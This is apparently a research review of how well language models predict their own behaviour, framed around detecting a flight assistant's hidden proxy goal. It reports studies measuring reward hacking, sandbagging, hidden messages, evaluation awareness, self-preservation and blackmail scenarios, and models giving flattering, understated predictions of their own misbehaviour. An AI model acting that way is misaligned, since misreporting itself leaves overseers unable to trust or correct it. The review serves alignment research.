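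Training in self-prediction also did little to improve general self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, the trained GPT-4o scored 0.48, compared with 0.47 before training. Its score rose from 0.26 to 0.41 on one task, predicting tokens, which closely resembles the training. It showed no clear improvement in its ability to coordinate with copies of itself, deliberately underperform or hide messages in text. That is partly good news, because those abilities could be dangerous, but it also suggests that the training taught a narrow skill.

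### Ignoring the hypothetical

Soon after the work appeared, some readers objected that the training may only teach a model to ignore the hypothetical wording. For example, the model could treat "If you were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would be the second letter of your response?" as "What is the second letter of the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji?" If it would normally continue the list with "Honduras", it would answer "o" without predicting its own behaviour.

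On this view, the advantage over other models is unsurprising, because the model only has to answer a slightly reworded question consistently. Any extra difficulty comes from doing two steps of reasoning at once, as when a model names the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". The calibration result doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model that ignored the rewording would spread its answers over the same countries it names when asked directly.

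The researchers replied that the wording "if you were asked" may not matter much, but that the model still has to find its own reply and then compute a property of it. Another model can work out who Bill Clinton's mother was from the same public facts, whereas GPT-4o could not work out Llama 70B's replies even after thousands of examples. A correct answer about whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option also tells us something about the model, however the model reached it.

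For finding proxy goals, both sides describe nearly the same process. A model that ignores the hypothetical wording, works out its reply and reports a property of that reply is simulating itself in the sense used here. It matters more whether the proxy goal influences the reply than whether this process counts as introspection.

The objection does show, though, that a model can ignore the wording around a prompt only if the question contains the prompt. In that case, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, developers could simply run the model on it. But if they ask about a situation they can't stage, such as an airline strike, a short description of it contains no booking request for the model to run internally. The model would have to imagine one first, and these experiments don't test whether it would imagine the right one.

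### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested a wider range of questions. It uses "self-modelling" to mean any ability to answer questions about one's own behaviour correctly, whether through self-simulation or general knowledge of how language models behave. Its benchmark has nine tasks, with prompts about mathematics, coding, safety and social bias.

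| Task | What the model has to give |
|---|---|
| Flip decision | Whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer |
| Flip rate | The probability that the edit would change its answer |
| Perturbation choice | Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer |
| Component attribution | Which part of the prompt, if removed, would most affect its answer |
| Edit proposal | An edit that would change its answer |
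| Output prediction | Its full reply to a prompt |
| Feature rate | The probability that its reply would have a certain feature |
| Self-accuracy | The probability that it would answer correctly |
| Confidence recall | The confidence it reported when it answered the prompt earlier |

Several of these tasks resemble questions an investigator would want to ask. For example, to find out whether arrival times factor into the flight assistant's goals, an investigator could ask it whether adding "must land by noon" would change its booking.

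Raw accuracy would be misleading here, because if edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall frequencies of the model's behaviour. A skill score of zero means the model does no better than the dummy.

With this correction, the idealizing predictor in the flight example would get a skill score of zero. It scores 99% among holiday bookings by always predicting a suitable flight, but the dummy predictor would do the same. The correction would not show that the tracking predictor is better, however, because its 90% accuracy would give it a skill score of −0.09. Subtracting a baseline can show that a high score contains no information about individual cases, but it can't make up for a test with too few situations that distinguish the predictors.

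The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. Zeng and colleagues describe this as far from the ceiling of 1, but the real ceiling is lower, because a perfect model can gain only 0.3 on a task where the dummy predictor scores 0.7. The models had some knowledge of their behaviour in particular cases but could still improve a lot.

More capable models were not reliably better. On flip decisions, some smaller models had more skill than several of the strongest ones. Letting models reason at length helped in some model families and hurt in others, so too little reasoning can't explain all of their errors.

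### How frontier models got simple edits wrong

One of the failures involved a school arithmetic problem. Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times Grace's weight, and the model has to give their combined weight, which is 623 pounds. Zeng and colleagues added a note saying that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, one pound less than the problem implies.

With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Their written reasoning shows that they noticed the conflict and usually decided to follow the note. Yet both had predicted that the note would not change their answer, because they would rely on the relationship stated in the problem, as a careful solver might. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction, which was correct under the benchmark's majority rule because the model changed its answer in only three of ten runs.

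Three models that behaved differently all predicted that they would ignore a wrong number, as an idealizing predictor would. Zeng and colleagues picked this one example to illustrate a failure, so it can't show how common the pattern is. But it shows that a model can mispredict the effect of one added sentence even when it sees both versions of the prompt. That is a problem for the idea that quoting a prompt is enough to trigger an accurate self-simulation.

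Other errors don't fit the pattern of describing ideal behaviour. Opus 4.7 was asked how many hours a puzzle would take and told to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. When asked which part of the prompt most affected its answer, it chose this second part, although it had ignored the instruction in all five runs. Removing the request for an answer in hours made a much larger difference, because the model then usually answered 60, the number of minutes.

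In a safety example, a user asked about over-the-counter substances that bodybuilders abuse. Opus 4.7 predicted that the edit most likely to make it refuse would be a warning to assume the worst about the request, but it answered all five times with that warning. It refused once in five times when instructed to format the reply as a list of short sentences, which made that instruction the benchmark's correct answer. One refusal could easily be chance, so the correct answer is uncertain, but the prediction was still wrong about the warning.

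In both cases, Opus 4.7 chose the part of the prompt that a reader would expect to have the most influence. Such expectations are often right, so models may get positive skill scores by relying on them, without simulating themselves. These expectations would help least with a proxy goal, because the model's behaviour then depends on something developers did not expect to matter.

### Training on many kinds of question

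Zeng and colleagues also tried to improve self-modelling with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own answers are correct. They generated questions from about 100 datasets, leaving out the four they used for testing. Training on a mixture of tasks improved the average skill of all three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. It also worked on the 4- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.

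The labels for most of these tasks came from each model's behaviour before training. As the previous section argued, such labels might go out of date and reward the wrong predictor. Zeng and colleagues checked this by periodically measuring the behaviour again and updating the labels, and found no significant difference in performance. They think the old labels worked because training changed the model only slightly. The result is reassuring for light fine-tuning but is little evidence about training that changes a model's habits substantially.

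They then varied the type of question, which Binder and colleagues had mostly held fixed. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict its own behaviour on only one task, its predictions often improved on other tasks too, but the gains were uneven and depended strongly on the training task.

The training method also mattered. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers, models performed far worse on types of question that the training had not covered. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards did not fix this. Binder and colleagues had also trained models on correct answers, and those models did well on new prompts with familiar question types but improved little on other tests of self-knowledge. In both studies, success on new prompts was a poor guide to success on new types of question.

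An investigator looking for a proxy goal will often need to ask a type of question that the model wasn't trained to answer. Developers might train the flight assistant to predict the airline, price and departure time of its bookings, and later want to ask whether it would cancel a booking if a cheaper flight appeared. Accurate answers to the earlier questions would be weak evidence that it could answer this one accurately, particularly after supervised fine-tuning. If the developers used reinforcement learning on a mixture of questions, they would have more reason to hope that the accuracy transfers, but they would still have to check.

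A harder form of training used conversations with several turns. Another AI model played the user and simulated any tools, in scenarios designed to bring out behaviours such as self-preservation. The researchers edited the conversation at a chosen point and let it continue, and a judge model rated the resulting behaviour from 1 to 10. The model in training had to predict this rating without seeing the full conversation.

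Training only on these predictions improved GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B on the nine single-turn tasks, but it made Qwen3-8B worse. Any transfer between such different tasks is encouraging. But the training transferred from long interactions to short ones, and developers would mainly want the opposite, since short behaviours are easy to check and long ones take a lot of resources to check.

### Whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself

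Zeng and colleagues found weaker evidence for an own-model advantage in cross-prediction than Binder and colleagues had reported. After training on flip rates, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did show an own-model advantage when paired with each other. The predictor's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

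The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Binder and colleagues found their clearest advantage for details of short replies, such as the second letter of a word. They found none when they asked whether "Are you sure?" would change a model's answer. Zeng and colleagues' flip-rate question is also about whether an addition to the prompt would change the answer. To simulate this, a model would have to work out two replies and compare them, but it may come close to the right answer using only general knowledge of what sways language models. The generic-subject control tests for such knowledge separately, using the same question about AI agents in general.

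Predictions of a model's behaviour can still be useful when the model loses its advantage at predicting itself. If Qwen predicts Llama better than Llama does, developers can ask Qwen. But the main reason to expect self-prediction to work in unfamiliar situations was that a model can run its own decision process on them. An outside model has to extrapolate from examples of the target model's behaviour, and in the cases checked, those examples usually fit both the intended goal and the proxy goal.

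### Predicting the result of later reasoning

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and this reasoning is usually much too long to simulate in one pass. *Me, Myself, and π* tests whether models can still predict what they will conclude. The researchers generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They had each test model reason through each dilemma ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave the two options. In separate runs, they asked it to predict this outcome without reasoning first. They also asked it to answer the dilemma itself without reasoning.

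Without training GPT 5.2 to predict itself, the researchers found that its predictions of what it would conclude after reasoning were much closer to its actual conclusions than its gut answers were. They measured closeness by KL divergence, which is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They conclude that a model can have access to the result of long reasoning before doing any of it, which would remove one of the main limits on self-simulation.

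Greater caution could also explain the lower KL divergence, which heavily penalizes a confident answer that turns out to be wrong. If asking for a prediction merely made GPT 5.2 more cautious, its probabilities would move towards the middle and the divergence could fall sharply, even if it couldn't predict what its reasoning would conclude. A useful control would ask for an equally cautious answer without mentioning the model's future reasoning.

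The researchers' own analysis of Qwen3-32B also leaves doubt about whether the model predicts itself. The model spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma when asked for a prediction than when asked for a gut answer. Transferring the wider pattern to the gut-answer runs reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two responses. The researchers suggest that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis, like the one that written reasoning would produce. But a model that reads a dilemma more carefully could move towards its reasoned answer without predicting itself. Like ignoring the hypothetical wording, careful reading may be enough to give the right answer, but it would fail wherever the later reasoning reached an answer that a careful first reading did not suggest.

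The same work found that, across four tasks, models without fine-tuning generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The tasks also included predicting a particular word of a reply and recognizing which prompt had produced a given text. But good performance on one task did not reliably carry over to the others. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was the best at predicting words and reasoned choices but did not lead on the tasks that required working backwards from an output. This matches the uneven transfer that Zeng and colleagues found after training.

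### Self-knowledge or similarity

Similarity between models could explain even a consistent own-model advantage. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey reports an objection from Song and colleagues, who argue that models predict other models better the more similar they are. A model is most similar to itself, so it should be its own best predictor. Song and colleagues found no additional advantage once they accounted for similarity.

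Lindsey thinks models do model themselves better than they model others, because they have privileged access to the concepts and patterns they have learned. He does not think the results show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing. He would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states and call a model's ability to predict its own replies "self-modelling" or "self-simulation".

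Similarity and self-simulation are hard to tell apart when the two models differ as much as GPT-4o and Llama 70B. A near-copy would make a better comparison. Developers could train two copies of the flight assistant on almost the same bookings, but include enough early meetings in one set to teach that copy the intended goal. The copies would agree on most bookings and differ in distinguishing situations. Developers could then have each copy predict its own choices and the other's.

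If each copy predicted its own choices in the distinguishing situations better than the other copy did, its predictions would have to depend on the part of its training that set the goal. If both gave the same predictions, their general resemblance would explain their accuracy on ordinary bookings but wouldn't help find the proxy goal. The experiment in which GPT-4o learned from Claude's replies is the closest test so far, because the old and new versions of GPT-4o were near-copies and the predictions leaned towards the new one. But the experiment didn't include the old version's predictions of the new one, so it's unclear how much of that accuracy required being the new model.

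## Whether a self-prediction describes the particular model or AI assistants in general

A model might predict its own behaviour well without any special knowledge of itself, just by describing a typical AI assistant, common faults included.

General knowledge about AI assistants would not help a model much in predicting its own proxy goals, because a misgeneralized goal is usually a departure from what people expect of an assistant. A model relying on that knowledge would predict that a booking assistant will get a traveller to a noon meeting on time, which is a good forecast for most booking assistants but not for the flight assistant.

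General knowledge about AI assistants would be more useful for self-prediction if many models shared the proxy goal. For example, sycophancy is a well-known fault, so a model that has read about it could predict it in itself. But if a proxy goal comes from one product's training data, descriptions of other assistants won't mention it.

### Asking the same question about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar measured how much of a self-prediction is specific to the model making it. In their main test, the generic-subject control, they give a model the same information but ask about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about itself. If the model knows something about itself in particular, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents do.

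They used nine evaluations. Three are based on exam questions and measure accuracy, sycophancy and reward hacking, which here means choosing an option the model believes is wrong in order to earn more points. Three others measure demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, lying under pressure, and the use of forbidden tools. Two come from a simulation in which the model plays an airline agent and a customer keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids. They measure how often the agent breaks the policy and how often it passes the customer to a human colleague. The last uses scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail, leak documents or let someone die.

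The researchers tested six small to mid-sized models and three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in all.

Each evaluation has several conditions, and the model predicts a rate for each. In the sycophancy test, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model can therefore score well by correctly predicting in which subjects it abandons correct answers more often, even if all its predicted rates are too low. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

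Measured rates contain chance variation, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. For each model and evaluation, the researchers estimated the highest correlation such a predictor could reach, which they call the noise ceiling. They left out cases where the measurements were too unreliable or the behaviour hardly varied. They chose their prompts and settings using one part of the conditions, wrote down their expectations, and scored the rest only once. Of the thirteen expectations, nine held in full, one held in part and three failed.

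| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Its own measured rates in other conditions, asked about itself | 0.19 |
| The same rates, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
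| Exact test questions, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

When models saw only a description of the test, their self-predictions were almost useless. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject. Seeing the exact test questions helped, but the typical correlation was still less than a third of the noise ceiling. Asking models about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking them about themselves. The self-predictions scored 0.03 lower on average, with a 95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher, so any advantage from asking about the model itself is probably small.

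The 0.35 for other models' answers is not directly comparable with the figure for a model's own answer, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors. In a fairer comparison, the researchers scored each model's answers about itself against its own behaviour and then against every other model's. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, so a model's self-predictions described other models almost as well as they described the model that made them.

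Records of past behaviour gave a similar result. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's measured rates than the model itself did, but it may be better at reading such records. The researchers therefore had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The average correlation was 0.24 for a model's own record and 0.25 for the others', so the useful information was in the record and any of the models could extract it.

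### Whether the control really removes the self

A model asked about AI agents in general might still simulate itself and report the result as typical. The control, which is meant to exclude self-knowledge, would then include it.

There is some sign that models predict behaviour by simulating themselves. In an exploratory test on exam accuracy, the researchers showed models the exact questions and asked them to predict the scores of other named models. The predictions fitted the predictor's own results (0.28) better than those of the model it was asked about (0.21). Reading a question seems to start the process of answering it, which affects the prediction whichever model it is about. But if self-simulation were the main source of the predictions, they should fit the predictor's own behaviour clearly better than that of other models. In the final test the advantage was only 0.02, and the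 larger advantage on exam accuracy in the exploratory data mostly disappeared.

The researchers also rewrote the instructions so that the word "you" did not appear before the final question. The difference between asking about the model and asking about AI agents was then 0.01 with a description and −0.01 with the exact questions.

When asked what it would do, a model tends to state a policy, such as never giving in, but when asked about AI agents, it estimates a frequency. In the original second-person wording, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI agents.

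If the flight assistant gave a higher rate for booking the cheapest flight than it gave for AI agents in general, developers could investigate the difference as a possible sign of a proxy goal. Blandfort and Pawar tested the idea behind this and found that the difference between a model's two answers didn't track how far its behaviour departed from the average of other models. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05 in four versions of the test.

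### How much there is to know about a particular model

If all models behave alike in a test, a model can't show any knowledge of what makes it different. The researchers therefore estimated the model-specific share of behaviour in each evaluation as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation across conditions is specific to the model.

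The estimated model-specific share ranges from about 0.04 for exam accuracy, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for breaches of airline policy. We can learn little from a null result on exam accuracy, because there was hardly anything model-specific to predict. Where the share is high, there was much more to predict, and the model failed to predict it.

| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Exact questions, about itself | Exact questions, about AI agents in general |
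|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Forbidden tools | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Airline hand-offs | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Airline policy breaches | 0.97 | 0.11 | −0.09 |

The two airline tests stand out because self-predictions did better there by 0.20 and the model-specific shares are high, but they are weak evidence of self-knowledge. Each test had only seven conditions, so the correlations are very noisy, and other models' answers about themselves predicted the behaviour about as well or better (0.24 for policy breaches and 0.21 for hand-offs). The low scores are also hard to interpret because the models saw only the opening of a long conversation.

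Demographic bias is probably the most informative of the nine. Its share is high, each decision takes a single reply, and the model is given everything the decision depends on. Yet the correlation was the same whether the question was about the model or about AI agents.

The share is only a rough guide because it depends on which models are compared. It is also an upper limit on what a model could report, since the model may have no access to some of its stable peculiarities.

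Other work on exam-type questions is consistent with this. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. A stronger model would be expected to predict better, given how little of exam accuracy is model-specific. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal activity or another model's. Over all the questions, a model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. But pairs of models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, which might hide information specific to one model. On the factual questions where they differed, the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5%, while in mathematics it had none.

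The classifiers use a model's internal activity, so the model might contain this information without being able to state it. The method could still be useful for proxy goals, because a test that averages over ordinary situations could miss self-knowledge that appears only in distinguishing situations.

After accounting for the average behaviour of the other models, Blandfort and Pawar still found a small correlation of 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20) between a model's behaviour and its self-predictions from the exact questions. The correlation came mainly from demographic bias and sycophancy. It might reflect self-knowledge, but a model that reads the questions carefully could also infer something about assistants in general that the average of these particular models misses.

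Comparing models with one another can also test for self-knowledge, because a generic description of AI assistants would not distinguish between them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with human ratings of their behaviour. The average correlation was 0.09, and the interval included zero. On guardedness, people and an AI judge agreed fairly well about which models were more cautious (0.63), but the models' own answers had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports did not consistently predict behaviour even within a single model, and that for several traits a higher self-rating went with less of the behaviour.

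*AgentHabit* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In that study, 14 models answered multiple-choice questions about their habits on everyday tasks, and they picked their own most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choice. But random choice is an easy baseline to beat. Always naming the most common habit among the other models might work as well, and the extra accuracy would then come from knowledge of assistants in general.

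### The flattering shift

Models consistently predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they worked from a description and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) also reports strong self-preferences across about 20,000 queries.

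Models' lower predictions for themselves can be more accurate than their higher predictions for AI agents. For reward hacking, models given only a description put their own rate 2 points too low on average and the rate for AI agents 31 points too high. Across all the evaluations, asking about AI agents removed most of the average understatement of bad behaviour, but the typical error stayed about the same size (0.24 with the exact questions, compared with 0.23 for self-predictions).

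That lean is still a problem for an investigator, because it pushes answers in the same direction as the idealizing predictor's errors. Making the question more explicit can increase the lean. When the researchers explained that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points, one Gemini model's average prediction fell from 75% to zero.

The models might have been concealing what they knew, so the researchers tried several ways to let them admit misbehaviour indirectly. In one, borrowed from surveys on sensitive subjects, the model says only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, and the researchers compare its totals with and without the sensitive item. These predictions had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. When the researchers asked in slang and remarked that models do this all the time, they got useful answers about forbidden tools from one model but not from the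 others. Concealment is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure, though these results can't rule out a model that misreports consistently.

It is also unclear why the generic question is less biased. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) found a similar effect when language models simulated people's survey answers. It suggests that third-person wording may make a model less likely to treat the question as an evaluation of itself, less likely to agree with the user, or more likely to estimate what a population would say. Its experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

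### Frontier models and unfamiliar goals

Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable improvement in self-prediction among more capable models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models scored 0.02 higher than smaller models when predicting their own behaviour from a description (interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a moderate improvement is possible. When given the exact questions, the frontier models scored 0.36 and the smaller models 0.32, and the frontier models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general.

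The frontier models also behaved too well in some tests to be useful subjects. GPT-5.5 did not use a forbidden tool in any of the ten final test conditions, so there was no variation to predict. It may behave the same way in deployment, or it may have behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The researchers could not tell which. If it was evaluation awareness, a prediction could match the model's behaviour in the test and still be wrong about its behaviour elsewhere.

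A more important limit for finding proxy goals is that none of the models had a known misgeneralized goal. The evaluations are public and mostly measure faults that people have already written about, so predictions based on general knowledge should be relatively accurate. If a model had a proxy goal that nobody has described, and it predicted its behaviour by simulating itself, it might give clearly better answers when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents. The study's results give little reason to expect this, but it didn't test such a case. Experiments with deliberately trained goals, covered in a later section, come closer to testing it.

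### The fixed-point problem

Models may lack self-knowledge only because their training doesn't reward it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. Each model saw examples from a group of yes-or-no questions and learned to state how often it would answer "yes" to questions of that kind.

The researchers then looked at how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when this meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This gap varies widely between models, so general knowledge of assistants does little to predict it. All four models became better at predicting their own gap. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation rose from −0.17 to 0.72.

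But the training also changed how the models answered. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions after training had a correlation of 0.95 with its behaviour before training and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so it had partly learned to describe its earlier behaviour.

The researchers call this a fixed-point problem. Suppose the flight assistant books the cheapest flight 90% of the time and developers train it to say so. If the training lowers the rate to 80%, the statement is wrong. The developers can measure the new rate and train again, but that may change the behaviour again. They need a fixed point, where training the model on a record of its behaviour leaves it behaving as the record describes, and they may not reach one.

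The problem is less serious when a model's behaviour changes little. Gemma 4 31B barely changed, and after one round its predictions fitted its old and new behaviour about equally well. The evidence on Llama 3.3 70B, which changed most, is contradictory. The study describes its predictions as partly out of date, but reports that they correlate more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74).

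Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's self-predictions can sometimes follow changes in its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if they removed a cue, such as a user's hint about the right option. All the labels came from the model before this training, and a penalty discouraged changes to its ordinary answers, but its behaviour still drifted. Where the old and new behaviour required different predictions, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgments of personal disputes and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its behaviour drifted further and its predictions fitted the old behaviour better.

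They also trained the model to give particular answers to nonsense questions, but did not train it to predict how a hint would affect those answers. It then predicted the effect correctly 90.5% of the time, while a version that had never seen the nonsense questions did no better than chance. The model learned a behaviour in one part of its training and could report it using a skill learned in another, which resembles what an investigator would want from a model with a proxy goal.

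The result doesn't solve the fixed-point problem for general habits. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one kind of cue and had it predict one reply at a time, to a question it could see. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict rates over many situations, and the gains did not spread widely to other evaluations.

### Predicting one reply and predicting a habit

Binder and colleagues, among others, found evidence that models can predict their own individual replies better than outsiders can. This seems to conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's results. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states is mixed.

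*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) helps narrow the disagreement by distinguishing privileged access from a stronger sense of introspection. A model has privileged access if its report depends on internal states that the input alone does not reveal, and it introspects in the stronger sense if it also represents those states as its own. The paper accepts that self-simulation would count as privileged access but not as the stronger introspection. Privileged access would be enough to find a proxy goal.

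Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training on single replies with 30,000 examples, and Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new categories of prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between its predicted and actual rates hardly changed when it predicted from a description, going from 0.18 to 0.19. With the exact questions, it rose from 0.45 to 0.50. The other three models also improved a lot on single replies and little or not at all on rates.

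The researchers suggest that this is because the two kinds of information exist in different forms. When a model processes a prompt, its internal activity already contains much of what it is about to write, and training only has to connect that activity to a report. A rate over many situations isn't present in the processing of any one prompt, and would appear only if somebody ran the model in all those situations. Training can then do little more than teach the model to associate a type of question with a number. This is a hypothesis, and the researchers have not looked for the information inside the models.

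The hypothesis explains the failures with descriptions better than the failures with exact questions. With exact questions, the model predicts its response to one question at a time and the researchers do the averaging, so it never has to know a rate over many situations, and better self-simulation should have helped. Blandfort and Pawar think the models already simulate themselves when they see the exact question, and that the remaining errors come from random variation between replies.

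The type of question may also matter. The training questions were about details such as the second word of a reply, while the evaluation questions were about, for instance, whether the model would give in to pressure from a user. Zeng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning transfers poorly to new types of question, which could produce the same pattern even if models could simulate the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar propose a test that would help separate these explanations, in which a model first writes out its reply to the exact question and then turns that reply into a prediction. A sharp rise in accuracy would suggest that the model could simulate the behaviour but did not do so when asked only for a prediction.

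## Long tasks and situations the model knows only from a description

Most of the self-predictions discussed so far were about a single reply to a prompt the model could read. But developers increasingly use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. An investigator looking for a proxy goal in an agent would often have to describe a whole task in a few sentences and ask the agent how it would handle it.

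### How errors build up over many steps

Suppose a developer tells the flight assistant that a traveller must be in Lisbon by noon on Thursday and asks what it would do. The assistant can probably predict its first step, a search for flights. Its second step depends on the search results, which the description doesn't include. If it predicts filtering the results by arrival time but would sort them by price, its predictions of later steps will be about pages it would never open.

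Small errors therefore add up quickly. If the assistant predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of predicting every step of a 20-step run correctly. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance is about 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. At 95% accuracy the assistant makes an average of one error per 20-step run. The share of runs it predicts perfectly could be anywhere from zero, if every run contained exactly one error, to 95%, if all the errors fell in the same 5% of runs. Real errors probably cluster, because a wrong prediction early in a run tends to make the later ones wrong too.

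The agent's behaviour also depends on its own earlier mistakes. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites evidence that models make errors more often when their previous responses contain errors. An agent that imagines a run without mistakes would not predict this increase.

Investigators don't usually need the exact sequence of steps. Many different searches and clicks lead to the same booking, so the assistant could mispredict a dozen of them and still predict the right flight. To do that without simulating the run, it would need general knowledge of its habits, such as a tendency to end up with the cheapest fare. Earlier results give little reason to expect this knowledge. Models trained to predict themselves failed on long written replies, and Blandfort and Pawar found weak self-predictions in their airline simulation.

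### Forecasting success on coding tasks

Researchers have mostly studied self-prediction on long tasks by asking the model to estimate the probability that it will succeed. The model then doesn't have to predict each step, and automated tests can check whether it succeeded.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first tested models on 1,140 short Python problems. Each model estimated its chance of solving each problem and, in a separate prompt, tried to solve it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, which showed a trend towards improvement.

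The researchers then gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 real software issues to fix, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the model estimated the probability that it would eventually succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

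The Sonnet models got better at telling successes from failures at first, but ended up worse than they started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they were failing. Several improved again when the researchers asked them to reflect on the answer they had submitted, but a forecast made after the task is finished is of little use to somebody deciding whether to let the agent start.

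A further experiment tested whether experience of failure helps. The researchers offered each model nine coding contracts in a row and let it see its earlier results. Each contract paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, and the researchers chose contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more contracts, accepting about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. But it became more cautious, not better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even.

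The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. This suggests that the stated probabilities reflect whatever guides the decisions, but are themselves wrong.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts before, during and after 100 harder software tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. A separate agent running on the same model made each forecast. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it also saw the proposed solution.

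The table shows the average forecast after the attempt and two ranking scores. A ranking score (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast afterwards | Ranking score before | Ranking score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
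| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the solution did not help any of the three models rank the tasks better, and it may have hurt. All three ranked them less accurately after seeing it, but the differences are not statistically significant. In one task, the forecaster first gave a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on a setting whose exact name it couldn't look up. It raised this to 82% after reading a plausible solution, which then failed.

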